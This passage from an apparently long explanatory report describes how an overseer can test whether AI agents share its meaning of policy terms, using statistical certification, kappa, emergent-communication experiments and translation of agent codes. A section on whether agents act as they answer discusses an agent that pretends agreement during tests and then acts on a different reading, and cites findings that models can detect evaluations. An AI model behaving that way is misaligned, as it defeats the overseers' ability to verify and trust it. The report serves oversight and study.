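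*Recertification* repeats the test at intervals on recent cases and removes any term that now fails. In the simulation, it found the drifted term and brought disagreement back to about 2 per cent, but shrank the core from 4.4 to 3.5 terms. In *renegotiation*, one agent then adopts the other's reading of a removed term, and the pair retakes the test to see whether the term can be restored. This brought the core back up to 4.0 terms.

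The simulated agent could switch to a new policy instantly and exactly, but a language model would need new instructions or training and might still apply the old reading in some cases. In the department, O's verdicts should set the standard, not those of the agent with the longer record.

If a certificate goes stale between scheduled tests, the agents keep using it until the next test. O can shorten this period by repeating the test whenever somebody updates a model or edits a system prompt.

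### How many cases are enough

If there are no contradictions, Wilson's formula simplifies to u = z²/(k + z²). With a threshold of 5 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the term passes once k reaches 52. But a term with a true contradiction rate of exactly 5 per cent has a 0.95⁵², or 6.9 per cent, chance of producing no contradictions in 52 comparisons. This exceeds the protocol's stated limit of 5 per cent, so its guarantee is only approximate.

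An exact calculation requires 59 comparisons, the smallest k for which 0.95ᵏ is at most 0.05. The table extends both rules to tests with a few contradictions. Its last two columns give the chance that a term passes at the sample size in the Wilson column.

| Contradictions | Comparisons needed, Wilson | Comparisons needed, exact | Passes if true rate is 5% | Passes if true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
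| 0 | 52 | 59 | 6.9% | 59% |
| 1 | 87 | 93 | 6.4% | 78% |
| 2 | 118 | 124 | 6.2% | 88% |
| 3 | 147 | 153 | 6.1% | 94% |

The shortest test often rejects good terms because it allows no contradictions. Two parties who contradict each other on only 1 per cent of cases fail it about four times in ten, but they nearly always pass a test with about 150 comparisons.

Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, compared ten ways to calculate such bounds from samples of 30. They found that Wilson's method was systematically biased. For small proportions, its upper bound tends to be higher than necessary, but at some values its coverage falls below the stated confidence level. O's test falls short in this way because O chooses the smallest sample that can pass. With 60 comparisons, the same rule would pass a term with a true rate of 5 per cent only 4.6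 per cent of the time.

The coverage of the exact Clopper-Pearson method never fell below the stated confidence level. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports that some regulators require exact methods for this reason, but warns that these methods have drawbacks. Here the drawback is having to make six or seven more comparisons per term, which seems worthwhile for "authorised".

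Stricter thresholds require more comparisons. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest thresholds of 2 to 5 per cent for safety-critical uses and 10 to 20 per cent for exploratory ones. At 2 per cent, the exact method requires 149 comparisons with no contradictions. The simulated agents with identical policies would almost never have passed such a test, because noise alone made them contradict each other about 2 per cent of the time.

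Testing more terms raises the chance that at least one passes wrongly. If six terms each have a 5 per cent chance of passing wrongly, and the tests are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent. O can bring it back to about 5 per cent by dividing the permitted risk equally among the six terms, which raises the exact requirement for each term from 59 comparisons to 94. Repeating a failed test until it succeeds also raises the chance of a wrong pass. A term with a 5 per cent chance of passing wrongly on each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten independent attempts.

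The calculation behind the 95 per cent figure shows that a term with a true rate above the threshold rarely passes. It does not show that a term that has passed has a 95 per cent probability of being below the threshold, which is how Schoenegger and colleagues state their theorem. Suppose that, of 100 terms, 90 have a true rate of 6 per cent and 10 have a true rate of 1 per cent. If each term must go through 59 comparisons without a contradiction, we would expect 2.3 of the first group and 5.5 of the second to pass. About 30 per cent of the certified terms would then be over the threshold. The researchers' own analysis also finds that when few terms are well aligned to begin with, disagreement stays high among the terms that pass, even with a strict threshold.

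### Terms that rarely apply

Two parties can pass the test without sharing any meaning if a term applies to few cases. Suppose O and A each call 2 per cent of cases "high-risk", and each chooses those cases at random. In 10,000 cases, we would expect:

| | A assents | A dissents |
|---|---|---|
| O assents | 4 | 196 |
| O dissents | 196 | 9,604 |

The two parties contradict each other on 392 cases, or 3.9 per cent, which is under the threshold. Coverage is 100 per cent because a dissent counts as a decision. But the parties agree on only 4 of the 396 cases that either one calls high-risk.

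A larger sample makes this worse. The random pair passes the Wilson test about one time in eight with 52 comparisons, but about 98 per cent of the time with 5,000, because the estimate gets closer to the true rate of 3.9 per cent.

*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this kind of agreement. *Beyond kappa* describes it as a comparison between the verdicts that two raters gave and those we would expect if their verdicts were unrelated. If pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share expected by chance, then

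κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The random pair agrees on 96.08 per cent of cases. The agreement expected by chance is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, which is also 96.08 per cent, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

Kappa can also make good agreement look poor. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* discusses two examiners who each gave a yes-or-no verdict on 60 eyes and agreed on 53 (88 per cent). Nearly all their agreements were "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. In the article's rearranged version of the data, the same number of agreements were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", and kappa was 0.77.

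*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports the more basic criticism that kappa estimates chance agreement as if raters were guessing, which is not how experts work. If two experts say "yes" to most cases because most cases are positive, kappa discounts their correct answers as chance agreement. O should therefore recheck the table of verdicts before rejecting the term because of a low kappa.

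### Choosing cases that can reveal a difference

O can avoid much of the problem by testing more of the cases to which the term applies. Suppose O picks 100 cases that O considers high-risk and 100 that O does not. A calls 90 of the first group high-risk and 1 of the second. If 2 per cent of ordinary cases are high-risk, the contradiction rate in ordinary work would be about

0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 1.2 per cent

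That is a comfortable pass, but A misses one high-risk case in ten. O would learn more by setting a separate limit for each kind of error. If A agrees with O on all 59 high-risk cases tested, O can be 95 per cent confident that A misses fewer than about 5 per cent of such cases in general. Kappa would be a poor guide here because it changes with the mix of cases. It is 0.89 on the 200 selected cases and about 0.75 on the ordinary mix, although A behaves the same way in both.

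If 2 per cent of ordinary cases are high-risk, O would have to read about 2,950 of them to find 59 that are. Reading only the cases that A flagged would be quicker, but O would never see the ones that A missed. O could instead combine cases that A flagged, cases that other people or programs flagged, and a random sample of unflagged cases.

Borderline cases are even more useful, and O can construct them. The test needs parties like D to separate the two readings of "authorised". If such parties come up in 1 per cent of ordinary cases, a random sample of 59 cases has a 55 per cent chance of including none. A model finder can supply a suitable case at once, as it did with E and F.

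A statistical threshold shouldn't decide what happens after such a case. In a test with 93 comparisons, the exact rule allows one contradiction, so A could call D authorised and still pass. O should therefore examine the contradictions in the ledger as well as count them. O can ask again about D and then about several similar parties, because the contradiction would recur if A read the term differently but not if it were noise.

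### The overseer as one of the parties

Schoenegger and colleagues designed the protocol for two agents, and A and B could certify "authorised" with each other while both counted D as authorised. But nothing in the procedure requires both parties to be agents, so O can also give verdicts on the cases and compare them with each agent's. O has to judge each case only once, since the same verdicts serve for A, B, C and D. Ideally, O would answer before seeing what the agents said, because a confident explanation from A might sway O's verdict.

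Suppose O gives an unintended verdict, at random, on 3 per cent of cases. If O judged the same cases again a month later, O would reverse about 5.8 per cent of the verdicts (2 × 0.03 × 0.97). An agent that knew exactly what O meant would still contradict O on 3 per cent of cases. O can estimate how much of the contradiction rate comes from O's own unintended verdicts by judging some of the cases twice.

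Disagreement between overseers limits how closely any agent can match all of them. Suppose O and a second overseer contradict each other on 12 per cent of cases. An agent that decides every case must contradict one of them on each of those cases. Its contradiction rates with the two overseers therefore add up to at least 12 per cent, so at least one of the rates must be 6 per cent or more. The agent can't meet a 5 per cent threshold with both, and further training wouldn't help until the overseers settled what the policy means.

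O's neutral verdicts are useful too, because they show which cases the policy has yet to settle.

### Compound terms and new kinds of case

Passing the test on separate words doesn't guarantee agreement on the phrases built from them. Schoenegger and colleagues note that two agents might agree about "high" and "risk" but not about "high-risk". In the department, O and A might agree on which parties are authorised and which payments are refunds. O could still use "authorised refund" to mean a refund that somebody has approved, while A takes it to mean any refund requested by an authorised party.

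O can test each compound separately, but there may be too many. Thirty adjectives and thirty nouns form 900 compounds, which would need 53,100 comparisons at 59 each. Quine faced a related problem with sentences too long for a speaker to take in, and suggested comparing ways of building sentences on short examples and extending the result to longer ones. O could similarly test "authorised" with a few nouns, although success with "authorised payment" and "authorised visitor" would be weak evidence about "authorised refund". A direct test is safer for compounds that determine what an agent may do.

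A term such as "sensitive" may cover one range of things in medical records and another in political posts. If only one agent makes this distinction, a test with cases from both fields should reveal the mismatch, but a test with only medical cases would not.

The statistics apply only to the population from which O drew the cases. Suppose A and O contradict each other on 1 per cent of this year's cases, and next year the department starts accepting a new kind of payment, on which they always do. If these payments make up a tenth of the work, the overall rate rises to about 11 per cent, although neither party has changed what it means by any term. O should therefore repeat the test when the work changes as well as when an agent does. Outsiders may also choose which cases an agent receives. Someone who discovers that B treats parties like D as authorised can send B only requests of that kind.

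### Whether agents act as they answer

The protocol assumes that agents answer tests the way they would apply the term in practice. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pretend to agree and later act on a different reading. The agent would have to recognise the test, foresee how its answers would affect what it could do afterwards, keep up the pretence and then switch back. They thought this was probably beyond current systems.

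The first of those steps is no longer very difficult, since research from 2025 and 2026, including *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), has found that leading language models can often distinguish evaluations from ordinary use. An agent that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it. An agent may also answer differently in a test without any plan to deceive. B might trace the whole chain of delegations when asked in isolation whether D is authorised, but check only that somebody had given D a task when D asks for a customer's file in the middle of a long task.

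Schoenegger and colleagues suggest testing at random times and holding back some cases for later tests. O can also infer B's verdicts from its work. If B hands D a file that its instructions reserve for authorised parties, O can record this as an assent to "D is authorised" and compare it with B's answer to the same question in the test. This requires O to judge the requests independently, including a sample of those that B refused, and it works only for terms that determine an action. It also can't distinguish a wrong reading from carelessness, because B may know what "authorised" means but fail to check. O could then ask B to explain the decision, but would have to compare that explanation with what B does.

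## What successful coordination shows about shared meaning

Experiments in *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) showed that agents can coordinate successfully while meaning different things by the same terms. So if A attaches a short code to each case it passes to B, and B handles thousands of them correctly, O can't conclude from those results alone that A and B mean the same thing by the codes. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues found the assumption that success implies shared meaning throughout research on agents, people and mixed groups, including Atencia and Schorlemmer's work on inferring a vocabulary mapping from dialogues.

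### Signalling games

In 1969 David Lewis explained how two parties could settle on a code without already sharing a language. In a *Lewis signalling game*, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. Both get the same reward, which depends on whether the action suits the state.

Suppose A sees whether a case is high-risk or routine and can send "amber" or "blue". B can hold the case or release it. Two codes work equally well:

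| State that A sees | Signal in code 1 | Signal in code 2 | Action that earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | amber | blue | hold |
| Routine | blue | amber | release |

A has four possible rules for sending and B has four for acting, including rules that ignore the state or the signal, which makes 16 combinations. Two always succeed, one for each code, and two always fail because B reads A's code backwards. The other 12 succeed half the time if the two states are equally common. Once A and B have a code that works, neither can gain by changing it alone, so keeping it is rational even though the choice of signals was arbitrary.

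The agents can learn a code from reward alone. If A happens to send "amber" for a high-risk case and B happens to hold it, the reward makes A more likely to send "amber" for such cases and B more likely to hold a case after "amber". A failure makes both less likely. Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, report that simulations have repeatedly produced codes this way, with many kinds of agent and no central authority. They doubt that such codes tell us much about language, which also contains grammar, ambiguity and words for things nobody can point to.

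In a *naming game*, agents meet in pairs and try to agree on a word for an object. A hearer that doesn't know the speaker's word learns it, and a word that succeeds replaces competing words. *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a large body of work in which whole populations reached a shared vocabulary this way.

A naming game can work even without rewards if both agents look at the same object. In *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023), the listener compares the speaker's word with its own. If what the listener sees is at least as probable given the speaker's word as given its own, the listener adopts the speaker's word. If it is half as probable, the listener adopts the word half the time. The shared object lets the agents correct each other, but it may not settle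 what their words mean. Quine's linguist and speaker both saw a rabbit, and the linguist still could not determine whether the speaker's word meant the whole rabbit or its parts.

### Full reward without shared interpretation

To study parties that perceive the world very differently, such as people and artificial agents, Kondylidis and colleagues removed the common object and put the sender and receiver in separate environments. The sender saw a red or green state, and the receiver could open or close a switch. The sender never saw the action, the receiver never saw the state, and neither knew which action was right for which state. They shared only the signal and the reward, which was 1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one.

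Each agent could act as sender or receiver, and kept separate totals of the rewards it had earned with signals it sent and signals it received. The receiver used its totals to set the probability of each action. If it had earned one point by opening the switch after a signal and nothing by closing it, it would open the switch 73 per cent of the time when it received that signal again, or 99 per cent of the time if it had earned five points. The agents also made some random choices early on to explore. Senders could invent new signals, and agents forgot those they hadn't used in their last 20 games.

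The researchers ran an experiment of 10,000 games and repeated it 1,000 times. By the end, two agents earned the full reward with about two signals. To test whether the agents understood each other, the researchers asked what the sender would have done on receiving its own signal. They counted the sender's intent as met if the sender would have chosen the same action as the receiver. This happened in only 49 per cent of games. The intent was nearly always met in about 40 per cent of the repetitions and almost never met in another 40 per cent.

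The same thing could happen to A and B:

| Case | A sends | B then | B sends | A then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | amber | holds it | blue | holds it |
| Routine | blue | releases it | amber | releases it |

Every case gets the right treatment, even though A sends "amber" for high-risk cases and releases a case when it *receives* "amber". The agents have learned a separate code for each direction, and the reward doesn't require the two codes to match. If each code is equally likely to go either way, they will match about half the time, as they did in the experiment. Kondylidis and colleagues call a mismatch a *successful misunderstanding*, meaning coordination that earns full reward although sender and receiver interpret the signal differently.

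The misunderstanding can do harm as soon as anyone else relies on the code. If O learns from A's messages that "amber" means high-risk and then reads B's messages, O will worry about the routine cases and overlook the high-risk ones. A new agent, C, would have the same problem, because no single reading of "amber" fits both A's and B's messages.

In the experiment, a third agent joined the pair after 10,000 games, and the average reward fell to 0.62. After another 10,000 games, the reward had recovered only to 0.80. Since a failed game loses a point, about nine games in ten succeeded. The populations that had started with a shared interpretation recovered, so the failures were concentrated among the rest, which must have failed roughly one game in five.

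The results were very different when three agents learned together from the start:

| Agents in the first 10,000 games | Reward | Intent met | Change for the next 10,000 games | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 49% | A third joins | 0.80 |
| Three, all interacting | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth joins | 0.99 |
| Three, with one pair kept apart | 0.99 | 50% | The pair may interact | 0.71 |

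Adding agents did not by itself prevent successful misunderstandings. About half the populations again ended up with them when four agents were split into two groups of two and played only against the other group. Kondylidis and colleagues found the same overall pattern when some states had higher payoffs than others, and when there were three states and three actions.

### Why the third partner matters

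A short argument explains the pattern, although it goes beyond what the experiments tested. Write sᵢ(x) for the signal that agent i sends in state x. Write lⱼ(m) for the state in which agent j's response to signal m would be right. Agent i always succeeds in sending to agent j if

lⱼ(sᵢ(x)) = x for every state x.

If the agents use exactly as many signals as there are states, sᵢ must be the inverse of lⱼ, so how j reads signals determines what i must send. Now suppose A, B and C all play one another in both roles, with full success.

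1. A and C both send to B. Each must send the inverse of B's reading, so A and C use the same sending code.
2. A and B both send to C, so they use the same sending code too. All three agents therefore send alike.
3. B's reading is the inverse of A's sending code, which is also B's own. So B would understand its own signals, and the same goes for A and C.

When coordination fully succeeds in a larger network, agents that share a partner must use the same code to send, and so must any two agents an even number of links apart. An *odd cycle* is a chain of partners that returns to its starting point after an odd number of links, such as a triangle. If the network is connected and contains an odd cycle, we can get from any agent to any other in an even number of links. We walk to the cycle, go around it once if the total would otherwise be odd, and then walk to the other agent. Every agent in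 such a network must therefore use the same code.

If a connected network has no odd cycle, its agents fall into two groups, and every link runs from one group to the other. Everyone in one group can then send code 1 and read code 2, while everyone in the other does the reverse. Such networks include two agents, three agents with one pair kept apart, and four agents who play only across two groups. The misunderstandings appeared in exactly these cases.

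More states make accidental agreement less likely. With n states and n signals there are n! possible codes, so if the two groups' codes arise independently and at random, they have a 1/n! chance of matching. The chance is 1/2 for two states, 1/6 for three and 1/24 for four.

Kondylidis and colleagues concluded that shared interpretations require at least three agents, and that every agent must be able to interact with every other. According to the argument above, those conditions are sufficient, because any three of the agents form a triangle, but they are stricter than necessary. Five agents in a ring should also be forced into one code, although each has only two partners. The experiments could not show whether agents need to be fully connected or only need an odd cycle, since the only network of three agents with an odd cycle is a triangle, which is fully connected. For larger populations,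 the researchers suggest something closer to the weaker condition. Three agents who all interact successfully with one another form a "misunderstanding detection" team, and anyone who then succeeds with one of them can be assumed to share their interpretations.

The argument depends on some strong assumptions:

- *Agents treat all partners alike.* If A can tell B from C, it can keep a different code for each. Language-model agents that know their partners' names and remember past conversations could do this.
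- *There are no spare signals.* Otherwise agents can use synonyms, and an agent may never hear its own word from anyone else.
- *Every link works perfectly in both directions.* Learning may never get that far.

The last assumption failed in an earlier experiment. In *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone (2020) trained ten agents to play in pairs, choosing matching actions after one sent the other a signal. Agents arranged in a ring earned more than those in any other network, but they developed local codes, and the same agent used different codes as speaker and listener. A ring of ten has no odd cycle, so even full success would have allowed this. But codes also stayed local when the researchers added a few links across the ring, although a link between agents two or four places apart creates an odd cycle. In both networks,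 the agents had learned to earn part of their reward by varying their actions, and they made poor use of the signals. Codes became almost perfectly shared when every agent could play every other agent.

### Letting an agent talk to itself

A quick way to find crossed codes is *self-play*, in which an agent communicates with a copy of itself. *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Graesser, Cho and Kiela, 2019) used self-play to test agents that each saw half of an image and had to pick the right caption from ten. Two agents trained together did well with each other, but in self-play they were right only 10 per cent of the time, no better than chance. In groups of three or more where every pair interacted, agents did as well with copies of themselves as with others.

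Graesser and colleagues also linked five communities in a chain. Agents in neighbouring communities understood each other almost as well as members of the same community did, but agents at opposite ends succeeded barely more often than chance. Each community contained triangles, so perfect success on every link would have required all the agents to share a single code. Success on the links was only nearly perfect, and the small mismatches added up along the chain, as they do when O checks A and relies on A to check everyone else.

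When a community of ten met a much smaller one, the common code that emerged was close to the larger community's. This should worry an overseer who joins a group of agents and lets reward determine what the signals mean, because the overseer may learn the agents' code instead of teaching them the overseer's.

Agents can keep separate codes even when their roles are symmetrical. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) randomly gave one agent a fruit and the other agent two tools. The agents exchanged one-symbol messages until one of them chose a tool, and both earned a reward if it was the better tool for that fruit. They chose correctly 97 per cent of the time with messages. They were still correct 88 per cent of the time without them, because some tools are useful for most fruits.

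Each agent kept its own private language, or *idiolect*. In self-play, where an agent is paired with itself, the success rate dropped to 67 per cent, below the rate for agents that could not communicate. The researchers also trained a program to work out from the messages which fruit and tools were in play. When the two agents exchanged roles, the program did no better than guessing from how common each object was.

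### Agents that agree about noise

A code that passes self-play can still refer to something the overseer would never guess. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied a game with photographs from 463 categories, such as beavers and bayonets. The sender saw two pictures, one marked as the target, and sent one of 100 symbols. The receiver saw the same pictures in random order and had to pick the target. In a harder version, the receiver saw different pictures from the same two categories, so a symbol for "beaver" would help but one for a particular patch of light would not.

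The researchers then replaced the picture data with random numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50:

| Trained on | Tested on the same pictures | Tested on different pictures | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pictures | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different pictures | 98 | 83 | 87 |

Agents that had learned words for things like beavers should not have been able to communicate about noise. These agents seem instead to have compared low-level features of the two inputs in each pair, as though a symbol meant something like "the brighter one". When the researchers switched the target to the other noise input, the sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99 per cent of pairs.

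Bouchacourt and Baroni also measured how similar each pair of pictures was in the sender's internal representations and in the receiver's. These two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.98. Their correlation with similarities in the original picture data, which came from a network trained to recognise objects, was only 0.33. The sender represented two avocados that were alike in the original data as very different, and a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly identical. The agents' representations had come to match each other by moving away from the categories people use.

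An overseer who saw only the photographs and the correct choices would probably have concluded that the symbols stood for objects such as beavers and bayonets, and nothing in the ordinary games would have contradicted that conclusion.

### Measuring whether messages matter

Agents can also earn a reward while ignoring each other's messages. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *positive signalling*, in which an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, from *positive listening*, in which messages change an agent's behaviour. Researchers had often confused the two.

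A common measure of signalling was *speaker consistency*, which records how much an agent's message m reveals about its own next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

The sum runs over all actions and messages, and SC is zero if the two are unrelated. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent chose an action and the payoffs changed every round. With two actions each, SC was 0.20, and one agent clearly announced what it was about to do. The researchers then trained new agents whose partners received a random message in place of the real one. SC was still 0.20, although the real messages could not have influenced the partners.

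This happened because one network computed both the action and the message, and its inner layers sorted situations by the action they called for. The messages followed that sorting even when the researchers did not train the part of the network that produced them. When actions and messages came from separate networks, SC fell to 0.03.

Lowe and colleagues proposed the *causal influence of communication* as a measure of listening. The experimenter changes one agent's message, keeps the rest of the round the same, and records how the other agent's action changes. Two easier methods can mislead. Comparing messages with the partner's actions across many rounds can miss an effect that depends on the situation. If "amber" makes B hold large payments but release small ones, the average may show no connection between "amber" and holding. Switching off the channel can falsely suggest an effect, because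 a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages it used to get were useless.

The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) adopted the distinction between signalling and listening. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak demand, since a single message that makes some difference satisfies it, and adds a stricter version. But even perfect signalling and listening would not reveal the crossed codes of A and B, because their messages always match the case and always determine what the other agent does.

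*Topographic similarity* measures how orderly a code is. It is the correlation, across all pairs of things, between how different the things are and how different the messages about them are. Suppose A describes each payment with two letters. The first is "a" for a large payment or "b" for a small one, and the second is "a" for a new customer or "b" for an existing one. Each difference between two payments changes one letter, so A's code has the highest possible score, 1. B's code swaps "a" and "b" throughout and also scores 1. Yet when A sends "aa" for a large payment to a new customer, B takes it to mean a small payment to an existing one.

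In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), Lazaridou and colleagues reported this measure for agents that worked from raw images. The agents reached 94 per cent accuracy on their training objects, using 1,068 different messages for 3,000 objects, but their codes were unstable and closely tied to the game. When the researchers changed the agents' viewpoints to make an object's position less useful, the agents switched to eight messages, mostly about colour.

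### From invented codes to language models

The networks in these experiments from 2018 to 2021 were small and began without any language. Later studies looked more closely at what agents perceive. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) has the receiver find the target among 128 images and examines what leads agents to describe an image's content instead of sending something like a hash of it. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) varies how agents process images and relates the differences to the codes they develop.

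In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) taught agents invented words such as "slithy" and "mimsy" for groups of photographs. All the agents received the photographs through the same fixed image-recognition model. They learned a word easily if it covered one kind of thing or two that looked alike. When a word covered two kinds as different as frogs and trucks, their accuracy fell towards chance. Visual similarity predicted how well they learned a word, and similarity of meaning added almost nothing to the prediction.

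Agents that had learned from different examples could still agree on the words. A comparison with agents that received no feedback from one another indicated that most of this agreement came from the common image model, and that talking only refined it. The learners were simple programs, so the result may not carry over to large language models. But it suggests a reason for caution when A and B are copies of one model. They may agree on a term because they perceive cases the same way, while O, who perceives them differently, may not share their understanding of it. A policy term can also group unlike things, as the word for frogs and trucks did. "High-risk" might cover both large refunds and changes of address, which have little in common except that O worries about them.

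In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of language models play a naming game in which pairs were rewarded for choosing the same name. Whole populations settled on a single name without central coordination. A population could develop a strong preference for certain names even when its members had none individually, and a small committed group could overturn an established name.

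These conventions concerned which name to use, so they are better evidence that language models can agree on a word than that they can agree on what it covers. Language models also start with the meanings that words have in human text, so two of them are unlikely to use "approve" in opposite ways depending on who is speaking. Such a mismatch is more plausible with a status code that the department made up last month, because the models have much less information about what it means.

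### Exchanging partners, roles and inputs

O can test A and B by changing the conditions under which they succeed. O should run the tests on copies of the agents and the department's records, because a failed test may release a payment.

Exchanging roles is the easiest test to run. O takes messages that A sent to B, gives them, without the cases, to a copy of A, and checks whether the copy does what B did. With the crossed codes, the copy would release every case that A had marked as high-risk.

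O can then change partners. Agents that have worked only in fixed pairs, or only across two teams, should work with some of the others, so that the network includes at least one triangle. O should also be part of a triangle, both sending and receiving. If O, A and B succeed in every direction and the assumptions above hold, they share one code. O's signals have to stay fixed during the test, or O may adapt to the agents. Ideally, new partners should come from a different AI model, since a copy of A may share A's mistakes.

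O can test what the code is about by scrambling the text of some cases until nothing in them could be high-risk or routine. If A and B still coordinate on these cases, they are responding to something other than what O cares about. O should also change a few messages while keeping the cases unchanged, to check that B is using the messages and not working out the answer from the file.

The new inputs should include requests from parties like D. Otherwise, O's reading of "authorised" and the looser reading will earn the same reward with every partner and in every role.

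## Translating codes that agents have developed

Once O knows that A and B rely on a code, somebody still has to find out what its signals mean. Suppose A attaches a message to every case it passes to B, and O has the logs but no dictionary. A might send invented symbols such as "zu" and "ka", or English words with changed meanings. It might also send vectors (lists of numbers) copied from inside one language model into another. O could easily overlook a code made of English words because the log looks readable.

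### Matching messages by the beliefs they produce

Translators of human languages usually start from texts that exist in both languages, but nobody has written such texts for A's code. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) proposed comparing the beliefs that a listener would form about the sender's situation after hearing each message. On their account, two messages mean the same if they produce the same beliefs. "Neuralese" is a nickname for codes that neural networks invent.

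Suppose A passes on address changes and large refunds, which are equally common. O knows how often A sends each symbol for each kind of case, and how often the department's staff use two phrases for the same kinds of case:

| Message | Used for address changes | Used for large refunds | Resulting belief that it is an address change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "zu" (A) | 90% | 10% | 0.9 |
| "ka" (A) | 10% | 90% | 0.1 |
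| "check the customer" (staff) | 40% | 10% | 0.8 |
| "please check" (staff) | 60% | 90% | 0.4 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. The belief that a message m gives a listener about a situation x is

β_m(x) = p(m | x) p(x) / Σ p(m | x′) p(x′)

where the sum runs over all the situations x′. For "check the customer", this is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.8. The *divergence* between a message m and a phrase w is

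D(m, w) = Σ β_m(x) ln [β_m(x) / β_w(x)]

The divergence is zero if the two beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. For "zu" and "check the customer", it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. For "zu" and "please check", it is 0.55, so "zu" translates as "check the customer". For "ka", the divergence is 1.15 with "check the customer" and 0.23 with "please check", so "ka" translates as "please check".

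In practice the listener may already know something, such as the amount of the payment. The full method therefore averages the divergence over the situations in which both messages are likely. There are usually too many situations to include them all, so Andreas and colleagues estimated the average from a sample.

A simpler method would choose the phrase that staff most often use in the situations where A sends the symbol. Staff would say "please check" 63 per cent of the time when A sends "zu" (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) and 87 per cent of the time when A sends "ka". The simpler method therefore translates both symbols as "please check" and loses the only distinction A was making. It favours phrases that people use for nearly everything, even where they tell the listener little. In slides of the same title, Andreas, Dragan and Klein give the example of a question that one speaker answers with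 "not sure" and most others answer with "yes", so that matching by frequency would translate "not sure" as "yes".

A translator could also match messages by what they make a listener do. Andreas and colleagues rejected this option using an example in which one language has a name for each of three shapes, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever that depends on the shape's size. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener the most accurate belief available, but in this example only "few" makes the listener pull the right lever. They preferred accurate beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents, which is also what an overseer wants.

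They also proved that accurate beliefs limit the damage to performance. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the average divergence is at most D, a listener who makes the best use of its beliefs loses at most √(2D) by receiving the translation instead of the original message. For "zu", that limit is 0.27. The actual loss can be smaller. For example, a listener who had to guess the kind of case would guess "address change" either way and lose nothing.

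Andreas and colleagues tested the method on agents that exchanged vectors of 64 numbers. In two games, the listener had to identify a colour or a photograph of a bird. In a third, two cars that could not see each other had to cross a junction without colliding. A program that imitated human listeners read each translation and guessed which of two situations the sender was in. Its guesses matched those of real people 83 per cent of the time for colours and 77 per cent for the other games. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, where chance is 50:

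| Game | People's own words | Agents' messages, matched by frequency | Agents' messages, matched by belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 83 | 72 | 86 |
| Birds | 77 | 57 | 75 |
| Driving | 77 | 45 | 57 |

Belief matching worked well when one message described one thing. It did much worse in the driving game, which takes many steps and allows many strategies. In the simpler games, translating from English into the agents' code also scored lower than translating the other way, at 73 per cent for colours and 60 per cent for birds. An overseer may therefore find it easier to read a code than to give instructions in it.

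The method always chooses from a list of existing phrases, so O should check the divergence as well as the translation. A large divergence means that no phrase on the list fits. This would probably happen with agents like those that could coordinate on random noise, because staff have no phrases for such patterns. The method also assumes that both agents use messages the same way. If A and B have crossed codes, O needs a separate dictionary for each sender.

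### Translating without paired records

O may have no record of how people describe the situations in which A sends each message. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried to translate agents' messages without pairing any of them with a description. The sender saw one photograph and sent six symbols from a set of 64, and the receiver had to pick out that photograph from among ten.

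They then trained a translation program on two separate collections, one of the agents' messages and one of English captions for photographs. They started with a language model already trained on English and trained it further on the messages. The program then learned by translating in both directions, with the goal that a message translated into English and back would come out unchanged.

The researchers ran four versions of the game, which differed in the nine wrong photographs. The first column describes these for a target that shows a giraffe:

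| Wrong photographs | Receiver correct | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from each of nine other categories | 78% | 9.2 | 0.191 |
| Other giraffes | 71% | 7.4 | 0.180 |
| Any photographs | 80% | 6.9 | 0.183 |
| Animals of any kind | 77% | 6.1 | 0.176 |

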